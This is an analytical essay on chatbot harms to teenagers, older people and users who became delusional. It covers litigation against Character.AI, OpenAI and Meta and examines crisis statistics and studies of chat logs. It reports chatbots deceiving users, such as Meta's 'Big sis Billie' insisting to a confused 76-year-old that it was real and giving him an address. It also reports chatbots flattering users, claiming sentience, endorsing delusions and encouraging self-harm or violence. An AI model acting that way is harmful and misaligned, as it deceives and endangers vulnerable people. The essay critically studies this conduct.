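In October 2025, before any trial, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November, and limited them to two hours a day until then. The ban removed the product's main use for an entire age group, which made it a far bigger restriction than a crisis message. It also depended on the company identifying which users were under 18.

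The companies and Garcia told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. In one of them, a chatbot had allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents would be a reasonable response to limits on screen time. The filings contained no admission of liability and no details of the terms, according to Fortune (2026). The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). If the settlement is completed, no jury will hear the evidence on what the app did to her son.

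Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owed more than $50 million and blamed high development costs. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) gives legal trouble as one cause among others.

The assets for sale included these young users' accounts, which held their conversations with characters they had treated as friends, therapists and romantic partners. Forty-two state attorneys general tried to block the sale. They counted more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

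A newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million. Harrison Dupré identifies its backer as the New York investment firm Octave Advisors. Disney won a licence to some of the technology for $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises not to transfer under-18s' accounts or data to the buyer, which will receive adults' chat histories. The promise may not protect a child who passed for an adult when signing up, unless the company has since spotted the mistake. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

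*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that the company sought to sell its assets free and clear of claims, to the fullest extent the law allows. If the court agrees, anyone harmed by the app who hasn't yet sued may have to seek compensation from what remains of the bankrupt company rather than from the business that now runs the characters.

### The suits against OpenAI

Now that Character.AI's cases have settled, the cases against OpenAI are the most likely to test in court whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide. On 3 February 2026 a California judge joined 12 suits, including the Raines', in one proceeding called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported joining the suits and the Raines opposed it. The judge paused all the cases until a coordinating judge could take over. That delay may explain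 why the Raines objected, since their case had started months before most of the others.

Coordination lets one judge manage documents, witnesses and shared legal questions, but each plaintiff's case remains separate. The lawyers who requested it argued that the cases involved the same product, and even the same version, and blamed the same features: a lasting memory of intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy and constant availability. Even if a court found those features defective, each family would still have to show that the features contributed to its own loss.

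Eight of the 12 suits appeared in that request. Five of these concerned the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), which also cautions that the request is a partisan document. The plaintiffs in the other three survived and allege psychological harm, including delusions. A separate wrongful-death suit continues in federal court. Judge Seeborg declined to halt it in April 2026 because he doubted that the state proceeding would resolve all of its issues (Daily Journal, 2026).

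More families have sued since. On 14 October the parents of 15-year-old Mathias Habib sued over his death. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that he had no history of mental illness and that three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering. They also say that police found no family or emotional cause.

If that account holds up, Habib's case will be harder for OpenAI to answer than Raine's, because OpenAI can't point to years of earlier suicidal thoughts. But the absence of a known cause is weak evidence for any particular cause. Families and therapists miss a great deal, as Rottenberg's did. A teenager who is already becoming depressed may also be drawn to conversations about whether life is worth living, so it will matter what order events appear in the chat log and whether the chatbot raised the subject first, as his parents say it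 did.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving parents and the public by saying its products were safe when they weren't. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

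The hardest question in the families' suits is whether ChatGPT caused a death. A state suing for deception generally doesn't have to prove that it did, as long as the state shows that OpenAI misled parents about the risks. A win for the states would therefore provide little evidence of how often ChatGPT contributes to suicide.

No suicide case against either company appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case rests on causation and misuse. In a case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI would find it difficult to claim the same lack of knowledge against the Raines if its own system did flag hundreds of their son's messages.

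### How many users show signs of crisis

*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which OpenAI published two months after the Raines sued, estimates how often such conversations happen. The third column below applies its percentages to 800 million weekly users, the number the Australian Psychological Society used at the time.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People each week | Share of messages |
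|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person may show more than one sign, so the rows overlap, and the number of people affected lies between 1.2 million and just under 3 million. With the 900 million users that OpenAI claimed for ChatGPT by August 2026, the first row would rise to 1.35 million. These figures are weekly, so if different people appear from one week to the next, the number over a year is much larger.

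To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of worrying conversations, had outside clinicians review them, and then used automated tools to look for matches in real use. Rare events are hard to count this way. Suppose 1,000 of a million users express suicidal plans, and the system catches 800 of them but wrongly flags 700 of the other 999,000, an error rate below 0.1%. It will report 1,500 people, or 0.15%, when the true figure is 0.1%, and nearly half of those it flags will be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives, but does not give the error rates needed to correct the total.

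The system will also miss people. Some may write only that they feel like a burden, which Saltz and Leibowicz list among the implicit signs that are harder to detect. Others may never mention their plans to ChatGPT.

### Is 1.2 million a lot?

In the US government's 2023 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 5% of adults said they had seriously thought about suicide in the past year, and 1.4% said they had made a plan. The planning figure is the closer match for what OpenAI measured. OpenAI's 0.15% is smaller, but it covers a week rather than a year.

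Comparing the two figures requires assuming how long each person's planning lasts. If it lasted one week, about 0.03% of adults would be planning suicide in any given week. If it lasted between five and six weeks, the weekly share would be about 0.15%, which would match OpenAI's figure if everyone told ChatGPT. Nobody knows how long planning actually lasts. ChatGPT's users also live all over the world and include teenagers, who report suicidal thoughts more often than adults do.

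OpenAI's estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT's users are more or less suicidal than other people, and even a clear difference wouldn't show how using ChatGPT affects them. If people in crisis turned to ChatGPT because it is free and available at night, its users would have a high rate even if it helped every one of them. The rate could also be low despite serious harm to a few users, if most were healthy people who wanted help with spreadsheets.

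Deaths among users are weak evidence for the same reason. The World Health Organization's figures imply about nine suicides a year for every 100,000 people worldwide. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year, or nearly 1,400 a week, even if it had no effect on any of them. Many would have used it shortly before they died simply because they used it every week. A dozen lawsuits therefore can't show that the overall suicide rate has gone up.

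But the same arithmetic doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 1%, it would cause about 720 extra deaths a year, too few for anyone to notice in national statistics. It could also prevent 720 deaths without anyone noticing. The reason to take the lawsuits seriously is the content of the conversations, which the base rate of suicide doesn't excuse.

OpenAI also reported results from more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its automated graders judged that 91% of the updated GPT-5's replies met the company's standards, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared replies to 630 such conversations found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time across all the topics they rated.

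These are substantial improvements in what ChatGPT writes, but we can't tell from them whether fewer users attempted suicide. OpenAI also reported over 95% reliability in long conversations, which is more relevant to cases like Raine's and Rottenberg's than a score on single replies. On the day the Raines sued, the company had conceded that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation went on.

### Users who say a chatbot saved them

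Some people credit a chatbot with keeping them alive. In a study published in npj Mental Health Research in 2024, Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika and found that they were lonelier than is typical. Thirty of them, or 3%, reported that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts.

There are good reasons not to assume that the same share would hold among millions of users, although the benefit would be enormous if it did. The researchers surveyed existing users, so students who had quit Replika because it didn't help or made them worse were less likely to be included, and anyone who had died could not answer. Suicidal feelings also often come and go, so a person can't easily tell whether a conversation ended a crisis or the crisis would have passed that night anyway.

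The Replika survey and the lawsuits have opposite selection effects. The survey could reach only people who had survived, while most of the suits over suicide concern people who had died. The same chatbot could calm one lonely student and draw a more isolated one further from his family, so counting testimonies on either side won't show whether chatbots help more people than they harm.

A randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College, gives stronger evidence of benefit. Heinz and colleagues (2025) studied 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group, whose depression scores fell by about half on average.

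The Therabot trial is evidence in favour of chatbots, and it makes it hard to defend a blanket claim that they harm people with mental illness. But its results don't carry over easily to ChatGPT or Character.AI. The researchers had trained Therabot on dialogues written for therapy, and staff monitored its conversations and stepped in when a participant expressed suicidal thoughts or the chatbot gave a bad answer. Raine and Rottenberg had no such staff monitoring their conversations. Some of the benefit may also have come from the attention people get when they join a trial, since people on a waiting list get less of it. Kirk and colleagues found no such benefit from AI relationships without this kind of treatment.

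The Therabot trial was also much too small to measure an effect on suicide. Among 210 people followed for eight weeks, the expected number of suicides is close to zero, even if their risk is several times the usual level. Reducing symptoms of depression should lower the risk, but a treatment can help most patients and still be dangerous to a few.

### What could settle the causal question

Researchers can't ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot they expect to harm them, but they could compare two responses that both seem safe. When ChatGPT detected a crisis, it could randomly show consenting adults either the usual helpline number or an offer to connect them immediately to a trained counsellor. Researchers would then ask both groups about suicidal thoughts and attempts over the next six months and, with participants' permission, check their hospital records.

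Suppose that 5% of the first group would attempt suicide in that time and the better response lowered this to 4%. A trial would need roughly 6,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Deaths are rarer, so detecting a fall from 50 to 40 deaths per 100,000 would take about 700,000 people per group. Few health services could recruit that many, but OpenAI estimates that it encounters 1.2 million such users a week.

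That trial would show which response is safer. To learn whether chatbots raise or lower the risk overall, researchers would also need to compare people who use them with similar people who don't. They could, for example, exclude anyone in immediate danger, offer a large group of new users either an ordinary chatbot or one that declines personal conversation, and follow both groups for a year or more. People in the second group could still use an ordinary chatbot in another app, which would make any effect harder to detect.

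Character.AI's age limit offered another chance to compare similar users with and without access to open-ended conversations. Users just under 18 lost access in November 2025, while those just over 18 kept it, and the two groups were otherwise much alike. Suicides would be too few to compare. At ten deaths per 100,000 people a year, about the rate expected among older American teenagers, the 2.1 million minors' accounts would correspond to about 210 deaths a year, even if each account belonged to a different person. Chance alone could change that total by 20 or more. Suicide attempts and emergency visits are more common, so comparing them would be more informative. Researchers would need users' consent to link their accounts to health records, and after the sale the company that holds the adults' accounts will no longer hold the minors' accounts.

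## Meta's chatbots: romantic talk with children and the death of an older man

In August 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out for staff and contractors what the company's chatbots could and couldn't write. Meta offers chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, all of which it owns. The document contained Meta's own rules, whereas the families suing Character.AI and OpenAI had to start from their children's messages and infer what those companies had intended.

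### What the rules allowed

Meta's rules allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*. They included sample replies for romantic role-play with a minor. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* adds that a chatbot could also praise a child's body. The rules did prohibit describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta officially offered its chatbots only to users aged 13 and over, but 44 state attorneys general complained that the permission extended to children as young as eight, according to the Louisiana Attorney General's *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states*.

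Other passages let chatbots give false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, was puzzled that Meta would allow its chatbots to help with the argument about race. In Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), she distinguished between letting a user post troubling material and producing it oneself. This matters legally because a US law, Section 230, largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but it is much less clear that it covers what a company's own chatbot writes.

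Horwitz reports that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children, and its spokesman Andy Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". The passages are hard to explain as an oversight in a 200-page document, because they gave a general permission with several examples and senior staff had approved them. Meta kept the rules that allowed false information and romantic role-play with adults.

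### What internal rules can show

A chat log in which a chatbot flirts with a child doesn't show whether a safeguard failed or the company allowed the reply. The company's internal rules can show which. Some doubts about other evidence also apply less to Meta's rules, because Meta wrote them for its own staff before any dispute over them, and no campaign group chose the prompts.

But the rules don't show how often Meta's chatbots flirted with children. They defined acceptable replies, which were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", as eWeek notes. Whether a chatbot's makers allow a reply doesn't determine how often the chatbot gives it. Stone acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently.

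A few months earlier, when the Wall Street Journal reported on sexual conversations between Meta's chatbots and accounts registered to minors, Meta said that sexual content made up 0.02% of the chatbots' replies to users under 18 over 30 days, or one reply in 5,000. This figure doesn't measure how many children received such replies. If every teenager received 500 replies a month and the sexual ones were spread evenly, about one teenager in ten would get at least one each month. But a small group probably received most of them, since sexual role-play was concentrated among relatively few users in the records that Maheux and colleagues studied. The figure also depends on what Meta counted as sexual. If Meta left out the romantic talk that its own rules allowed, the figure excludes much of what alarmed people about those rules.

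Horwitz's other evidence about Meta's motives is weaker because it comes from unnamed people. Two of them told him that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had scolded managers for being too cautious and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. A lawsuit by New Mexico made more documents public in January 2026. Reuters reported that, according to these documents, Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to AI companions after safety staff warned about sexual interactions. Meta accused the state of choosing documents selectively, which is a reasonable concern about any evidence from one side in a lawsuit.

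### Thongbue Wongbandue

Horwitz also reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef from Piscataway, New Jersey. Wongbandue had a stroke in 2017, and his family say he never regained the mental focus to work in a professional kitchen. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away, so he had no diagnosis of dementia. The account of his condition comes from his family.

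Wongbandue had been exchanging messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had created. Meta had launched an earlier version in 2023 with the likeness of the model Kendall Jenner and promoted it as a supportive older sister. His family gave Reuters the full transcript, which is about a thousand words long.

His first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typo. He addressed Billie as a sister and suggested she visit him. His messages were often garbled. He told the chatbot that he'd had a stroke and was confused, and that he liked her. He never asked for romantic role-play, but the chatbot flirted with him and then said it had more than sisterly feelings for him. He answered that they should meet first. When it offered to come to New Jersey, he suggested going to her instead. He repeatedly asked whether she was real. The chatbot insisted that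 she was, gave him a New York address and a door code, and asked whether to expect a kiss.

The conversation carried a notice that AI had generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under Billie's name. A blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic, appeared beside the profile picture.

On 25 March 2025 Wongbandue packed a suitcase to visit his friend. His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of it, his wife hid his phone, and police told the family they couldn't stop him. He left for the train station at 8:45 that evening, fell near a car park in New Brunswick, and died on 28 March after three days on life support. His death certificate gives the cause as blunt force injuries of the neck.

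The rest is inference, and some inferences are stronger than others. The chatbot almost certainly prompted the journey, because he left to see a friend in New York and his family found no other such friend in his calls or texts. His daughter, Julie, thinks he would probably have stayed at home if Billie hadn't claimed to be real. This is plausible, since he kept asking whether it was. But he had ignored his family's warnings all day, and he might not have understood or believed an honest answer. The link between the journey and his death is weaker still. A confused man of 76 hurrying in the dark could have fallen on any errand, and the transcript contains no evidence about why he fell.

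Many users would have laughed at Billie's invitation to an apartment at 123 Main Street, or at least questioned the address. The same messages were dangerous to Wongbandue because of his condition, which he had told the chatbot about.

Meta's rules didn't prohibit chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing meetings, so Billie's messages didn't break them by doing either. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Billie and other Meta personas were still flirting with a Reuters reporter, often suggesting meetings and assuring him that they were real. One reporter's chats can't show how common this was, but they make it unlikely that Billie had acted this way only because Wongbandue's messages were garbled. Meta declined to comment on his death.

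Some states require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. New York's law requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. Such notices might have done little for Wongbandue, whose conversation was short and began with one. A rule requiring chatbots to answer truthfully when asked whether they are real would have applied when he needed it.

### New limits for teenagers

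In late August 2025 Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and to avoid discussing suicide, self-harm and eating disorders with them. It also limited which characters teenagers could talk to. In October it announced parental controls, and in January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready. Teenagers could still use its general-purpose assistant, Meta AI.

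Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation within days of the Reuters report. The 44 attorneys general sent their letter to Meta and 11 other companies. In September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Meta, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. Such an order doesn't accuse a company of breaking the law.

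New Mexico has gone furthest in court. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law, in a case mainly about children's safety on its social media platforms. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million and ordered changes, including restrictions on chatbots. *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, describing the restrictions as "a direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors". *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that the order covers only children in New Mexico and sets no deadline, and that Meta has said it will appeal.

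Later that month Meta settled with about 50 other state and territorial attorneys general, who had accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. Meta will pay up to $17.2 billion over ten years, limit teenagers to two hours a day by default, and block them overnight. Torrez told Gioino that he had hoped the deal would include New Mexico's ban on romantic chatbot conversations, but it doesn't. Calvert (2026) lists the main changes to Meta's products in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, and none concerns chatbots.

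The settlement may still affect chatbots indirectly. Within a year, Meta must check the ages of all users the settlement covers. Any commercial method it uses must mistake no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds for adults, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). If Meta applied the same checks to its chatbots, fewer children would pass as adults. But time spent messaging doesn't count towards the two-hour limit, and teenagers can still send messages during the overnight block. If Meta treats chatbot conversations in Messenger as messaging, neither restriction would limit them.

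The settlement also doesn't clearly protect Meta from future claims over chatbots. The states gave up claims arising from the conduct in their complaint, which they filed in October 2023, when Meta had just introduced its first AI characters. Individuals can still sue. The states also kept claims from investigations named in a letter from Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser. PPC Land notes that the letter isn't attached to the agreement, so the public can't see whether any of those investigations concern chatbots. On the day of the settlement, Weiser said that chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*). Torrez was already drafting a state law to extend child safety protections to chatbots.

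All of these limits depend on the user being under 18. Wongbandue would have passed every age check.

### Scam e-mails to older volunteers

Scammers can also use chatbots to harm older people who have never used one themselves. In 2025 Reuters and Fred Heiding, a researcher at Harvard, tested this by sending 108 older volunteers scam e-mails written by chatbots. They chose nine e-mails from five chatbots. About 11% of the volunteers clicked on a link, and five of the nine e-mails drew clicks. The researchers designed the test to see whether such e-mails work at all, so it can't show which chatbot writes the most persuasive ones.

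Because the test had so few people, the true click rate for similar volunteers could be between about 6% and 18%. After a click, a scammer usually still has to get a password or a payout from the victim, so a click alone is not a loss. The test had no younger group, so it doesn't show that older people are easier to fool. It also included no e-mails written by people, so it can't show that chatbots write better scams than criminals do.

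An earlier experiment by Heiding and colleagues, with 101 participants, made that second comparison. Generic scam e-mails drew clicks from 12% of recipients, compared with 54% both for messages that human experts had tailored to each person and for messages that AI had researched and written without human help. The 12% and the 11% aren't strictly comparable because the participants and methods differed. But the experiment suggests that personal details make people much more likely to click, and that AI can add them about as well as an expert.

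AI may help scammers more by speeding up their work than by making their messages more convincing. A scammer who once needed an hour to write a convincing personal message can now produce thousands, so even a low click rate yields many victims. Americans over 60 reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to internet crime in 2024, more than any other age group, according to the FBI. That total covers every kind of online crime, with or without AI.

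### How little research covers older users

Researchers know far less about older users than about teenagers. Most of the large surveys described earlier covered only teenagers and young adults. Surveys of all adults help only a little, because few older people use chatbots. Pew found in early 2025 that 10% of Americans aged 65 and over had ever used ChatGPT, compared with 58% of adults under 30. At that rate, a representative survey of 1,000 American adults would include about 20 older people who had used it, and perhaps one or two with serious memory problems. The number of older users has probably grown since, but researchers would still learn little from a general survey about those most at risk.

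People with cognitive impairment are especially hard to study. Some can't give informed consent, so researchers often exclude them, and others may not remember their conversations well enough to describe them. Their relatives may not know about the conversations. Wongbandue's family learned about Billie only when they looked through his phone the day after he fell.

Evidence of benefit is also limited. Many studies of conversational technology for older people are small and short, or tested robots and scripted programs that worked very differently from today's chatbots. Chatbots could still help older people. Linda Wongbandue told Horwitz that many people her age have depression and that she would not object to AI that helped someone out of a slump, but she did object to the romance.

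Researchers could learn more from an inexpensive persona test. They could pose as an older person who mentions a stroke, writes confusedly and asks whether the chatbot is real, then count how often it claims to be human or suggests meeting. Sending the same messages without the stroke and the confusion would show whether chatbots respond any more cautiously to a user who is plainly struggling.

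## Chat logs of people who became delusional

A delusion is a belief held so firmly that contrary evidence doesn't change it, such as a conviction that newsreaders are sending you private messages. When a chatbot told Thongbue Wongbandue that it was a real woman, he kept asking whether that was true, whereas someone with a delusion has usually stopped questioning the belief. Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality that can include delusions, hallucinations (seeing or hearing things that aren't there) and disorganised thought and speech.

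News reports often use "AI psychosis" for delusions that develop during heavy chatbot use. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, prefer "AI delusions" because it names a symptom rather than a diagnosis. Researchers can look for signs of a delusion in someone's messages, but they can't diagnose a psychotic illness from them. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, keep the more familiar term, although the review *The Parallel Consultation* points out that it isn't an established diagnosis.

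### Nineteen people and 391,562 messages

Between September 2025 and January 2026, Moore and colleagues asked for chat logs from people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They received more through the Human Line Project, a support group for such people. Journalists had already corroborated the events in some of the cases. After the researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, 19 people remained, who had exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots in 4,761 conversations. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. OpenAI had withdrawn an overly flattering update to that model in April 2025.

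One user grew attached to a character in a screenplay they were writing, and developed romantic feelings for the chatbot after it wrote love letters as that character. Another came to believe they had invented a way to see the future after the chatbot gave them a faulty physics explanation, and decided to notify space agencies. A third showed the chatbot articles that cast doubt on its sentience, but it dismissed the articles and persuaded the user that their discovery had put them in danger. One user died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

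The team created 28 labels for what a message might contain. Eighteen are for things the chatbot might do, such as claim to be sentient, and ten are for things the user might do, such as express suicidal thoughts. A message counts as delusional if its writer seems to believe something impossible or highly implausible, excluding jokes, fiction and metaphor. This is looser than the clinical definition, because a single message rarely shows whether the writer would keep the belief despite contrary evidence.

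The researchers used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it. To check the model, they labelled 560 messages themselves. For each code, they took ten messages that the model had matched to it and ten chosen at random. The model agreed with the majority of three human raters 77.9% of the time. It missed few matches, but the raters rejected 116 of the 299 it made. Among the 280 randomly chosen messages, the model found 49 matches and the raters found 25, so the model's rates are probably too high overall.

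### What the chatbots wrote

The judge labelled 15.5% of users' messages as delusional. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed nearly all the same messages and reported how accurately the judge applied this label. People agreed with the judge on 67% of the user messages it labelled delusional, and the judge caught 80% of those that people considered delusional. If those rates hold throughout the logs, the true figure is about 13%.

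Chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. Moore and colleagues report that more than 80% of chatbot messages were sycophantic in some way in their introduction, but say more than 70% in a chart caption. Both figures include messages that summarised what the user had just said, which a good listener also does. The 37.5% figure is more worrying because telling someone that their idea will change history could directly reinforce a delusion.

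These percentages mostly describe a few very heavy users. One person's logs contain 31% of all the messages and two people's contain 48%, while the five shortest logs together contain less than 1%.

Two researchers read every message that the judge had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. The table shows how often the chatbots responded in each way. They could respond in more than one way, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

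| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

Elsewhere in the paper, the figure for encouraging or facilitating violence is 17%. That may be a mistake, since 17% is also the rate for discouraging violence, and the figure in the introduction is also a third. In one exchange, a user who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend threatened to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and take revenge afterwards. The percentages are rough at best, because at most 19 people wrote these messages and someone who wrote 20 of them counts 20 times.

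### Why romantic conversations were longer

Every user treated the chatbot as a person at some point, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

Moore and colleagues also found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, more than twice as many messages followed, on average, as after other messages at the same relative point in a conversation, such as halfway through. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, more than 50% more messages followed.

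Romantic talk may keep people chatting, but people already attached to a chatbot may also both chat longer and talk about love. Long conversations also leave more time for romance to come up. Suppose nobody mentions love until the hundredth message. A 14-message conversation would then include no romantic messages, and any message in it would have at most 13 after it. A romantic message halfway through a 400-message conversation would have 200 after it. Romantic messages would therefore be followed by much more chat, even if romance had no effect on when people stopped.

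Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots stop expressing romantic interest in users and stop misrepresenting their sentience. The change might not shorten conversations if romance is only a by-product of long ones, but it would still stop chatbots from professing love to vulnerable users.

### Who influenced whom

Mehta and colleagues tried to work out whether the users led the chatbots into delusion or the chatbots led the users. They tested whether delusional messages from one side helped to predict later delusional messages from the other, beyond what each side's own history predicted. In their model, each delusional message raises the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of further ones, and its effect fades with each turn:

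increase in log-odds after n turns = β × e^(−λn)

β is the initial strength of the effect, and λ is how fast it fades. For the chatbot's influence on the user, β was 1.25, so before fading, a delusional message from the chatbot multiplied the odds of a delusional message from the user by about 3.5. For a typical participant, that would raise the chance from about 5% to 15% if no other recent message had already raised it. The effect halved in less than one turn.

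Users had a much stronger immediate effect on chatbots (β = 5.68) than chatbots had on users, but it faded so fast that the chatbots' effect was larger after about two turns. Over whole conversations, chatbots influenced their own later messages most. This makes sense because a language model writes each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier mistakes.

A version of the model in which chatbots had no effect on users fitted the logs much worse. This counts against the idea that the chatbots only echoed their users, but it doesn't prove that they influenced them. A user who was becoming manic might have written more and more delusional messages whatever the chatbot replied. The labelling may also have created some of the apparent influence, because the judge was shown the three preceding messages, and a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made it more likely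 to label the user's next message delusional.

### Newer models in the same conversations

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave newer models 589 excerpts from 18 of the users' conversations and labelled what each model wrote next. The original chatbots had shown delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming sentience, in 86.2% of their replies. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 15.6%.

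That comparison overstates GPT-5.4's improvement, because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original replies were bad. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, its rate was only 50.3%. The fall from 50.3% to 15.6% is a fairer measure of progress, and it is still large. The rate varied widely among other companies' models and was about 70% for a version of Grok 4.20 without step-by-step reasoning.

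Longer conversations made some results worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the excerpts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A short test would therefore make a chatbot look safer than it is for someone who has been talking to it for weeks.

### What a sample chosen for harm can show

The logs show that chatbots have endorsed delusions, claimed to be sentient and encouraged violence in conversations with people in crisis. The logs can't show how common delusional spirals are, because the researchers looked for people who had been through one. There is also no comparison group. If chatbots flatter healthy heavy users just as often, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people became delusional. The logs also leave out much of the users' lives. Someone may have stopped sleeping, started taking a drug or begun to develop strange beliefs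 before mentioning any of this to the chatbot. The researchers had no official diagnoses to check.

### Psychiatric records and single cases

Olsen and colleagues (2026) studied psychiatric patients in general, rather than only people who blamed a chatbot. They searched the electronic records of nearly 54,000 patients in the Central Denmark Region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including misspellings. PsyPost reports that they found 181 matching notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients, including worsened delusions in 11.

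The 38 patients in the Danish study are about 0.07% of those whose records the researchers searched. OpenAI gives the same percentage for weekly ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the match is a coincidence because the two figures measure different things. The Danish figure also doesn't measure the risk for chatbot users, because nobody knows how many of the patients used a chatbot. If a quarter did, the rate among users would be about 0.28%.

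The true number of affected patients may be much higher, because the search could find only cases that staff had written down. Aarhus University's *New research* quotes Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, calling the cases found "the tip of the iceberg". Mentions of harmful use rose over time, but he attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff. Some patients also used chatbots in ways that may have helped them, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. A doctor's note that a patient's delusions worsened while he was using ChatGPT doesn't show that ChatGPT was the cause.

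Reports on single patients give more detail about timing and other possible causes. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who believed that online media contained coded messages for him. Doctors had already diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot, so his chatbot use can't explain how his illness began, though it may have made his recovery harder.

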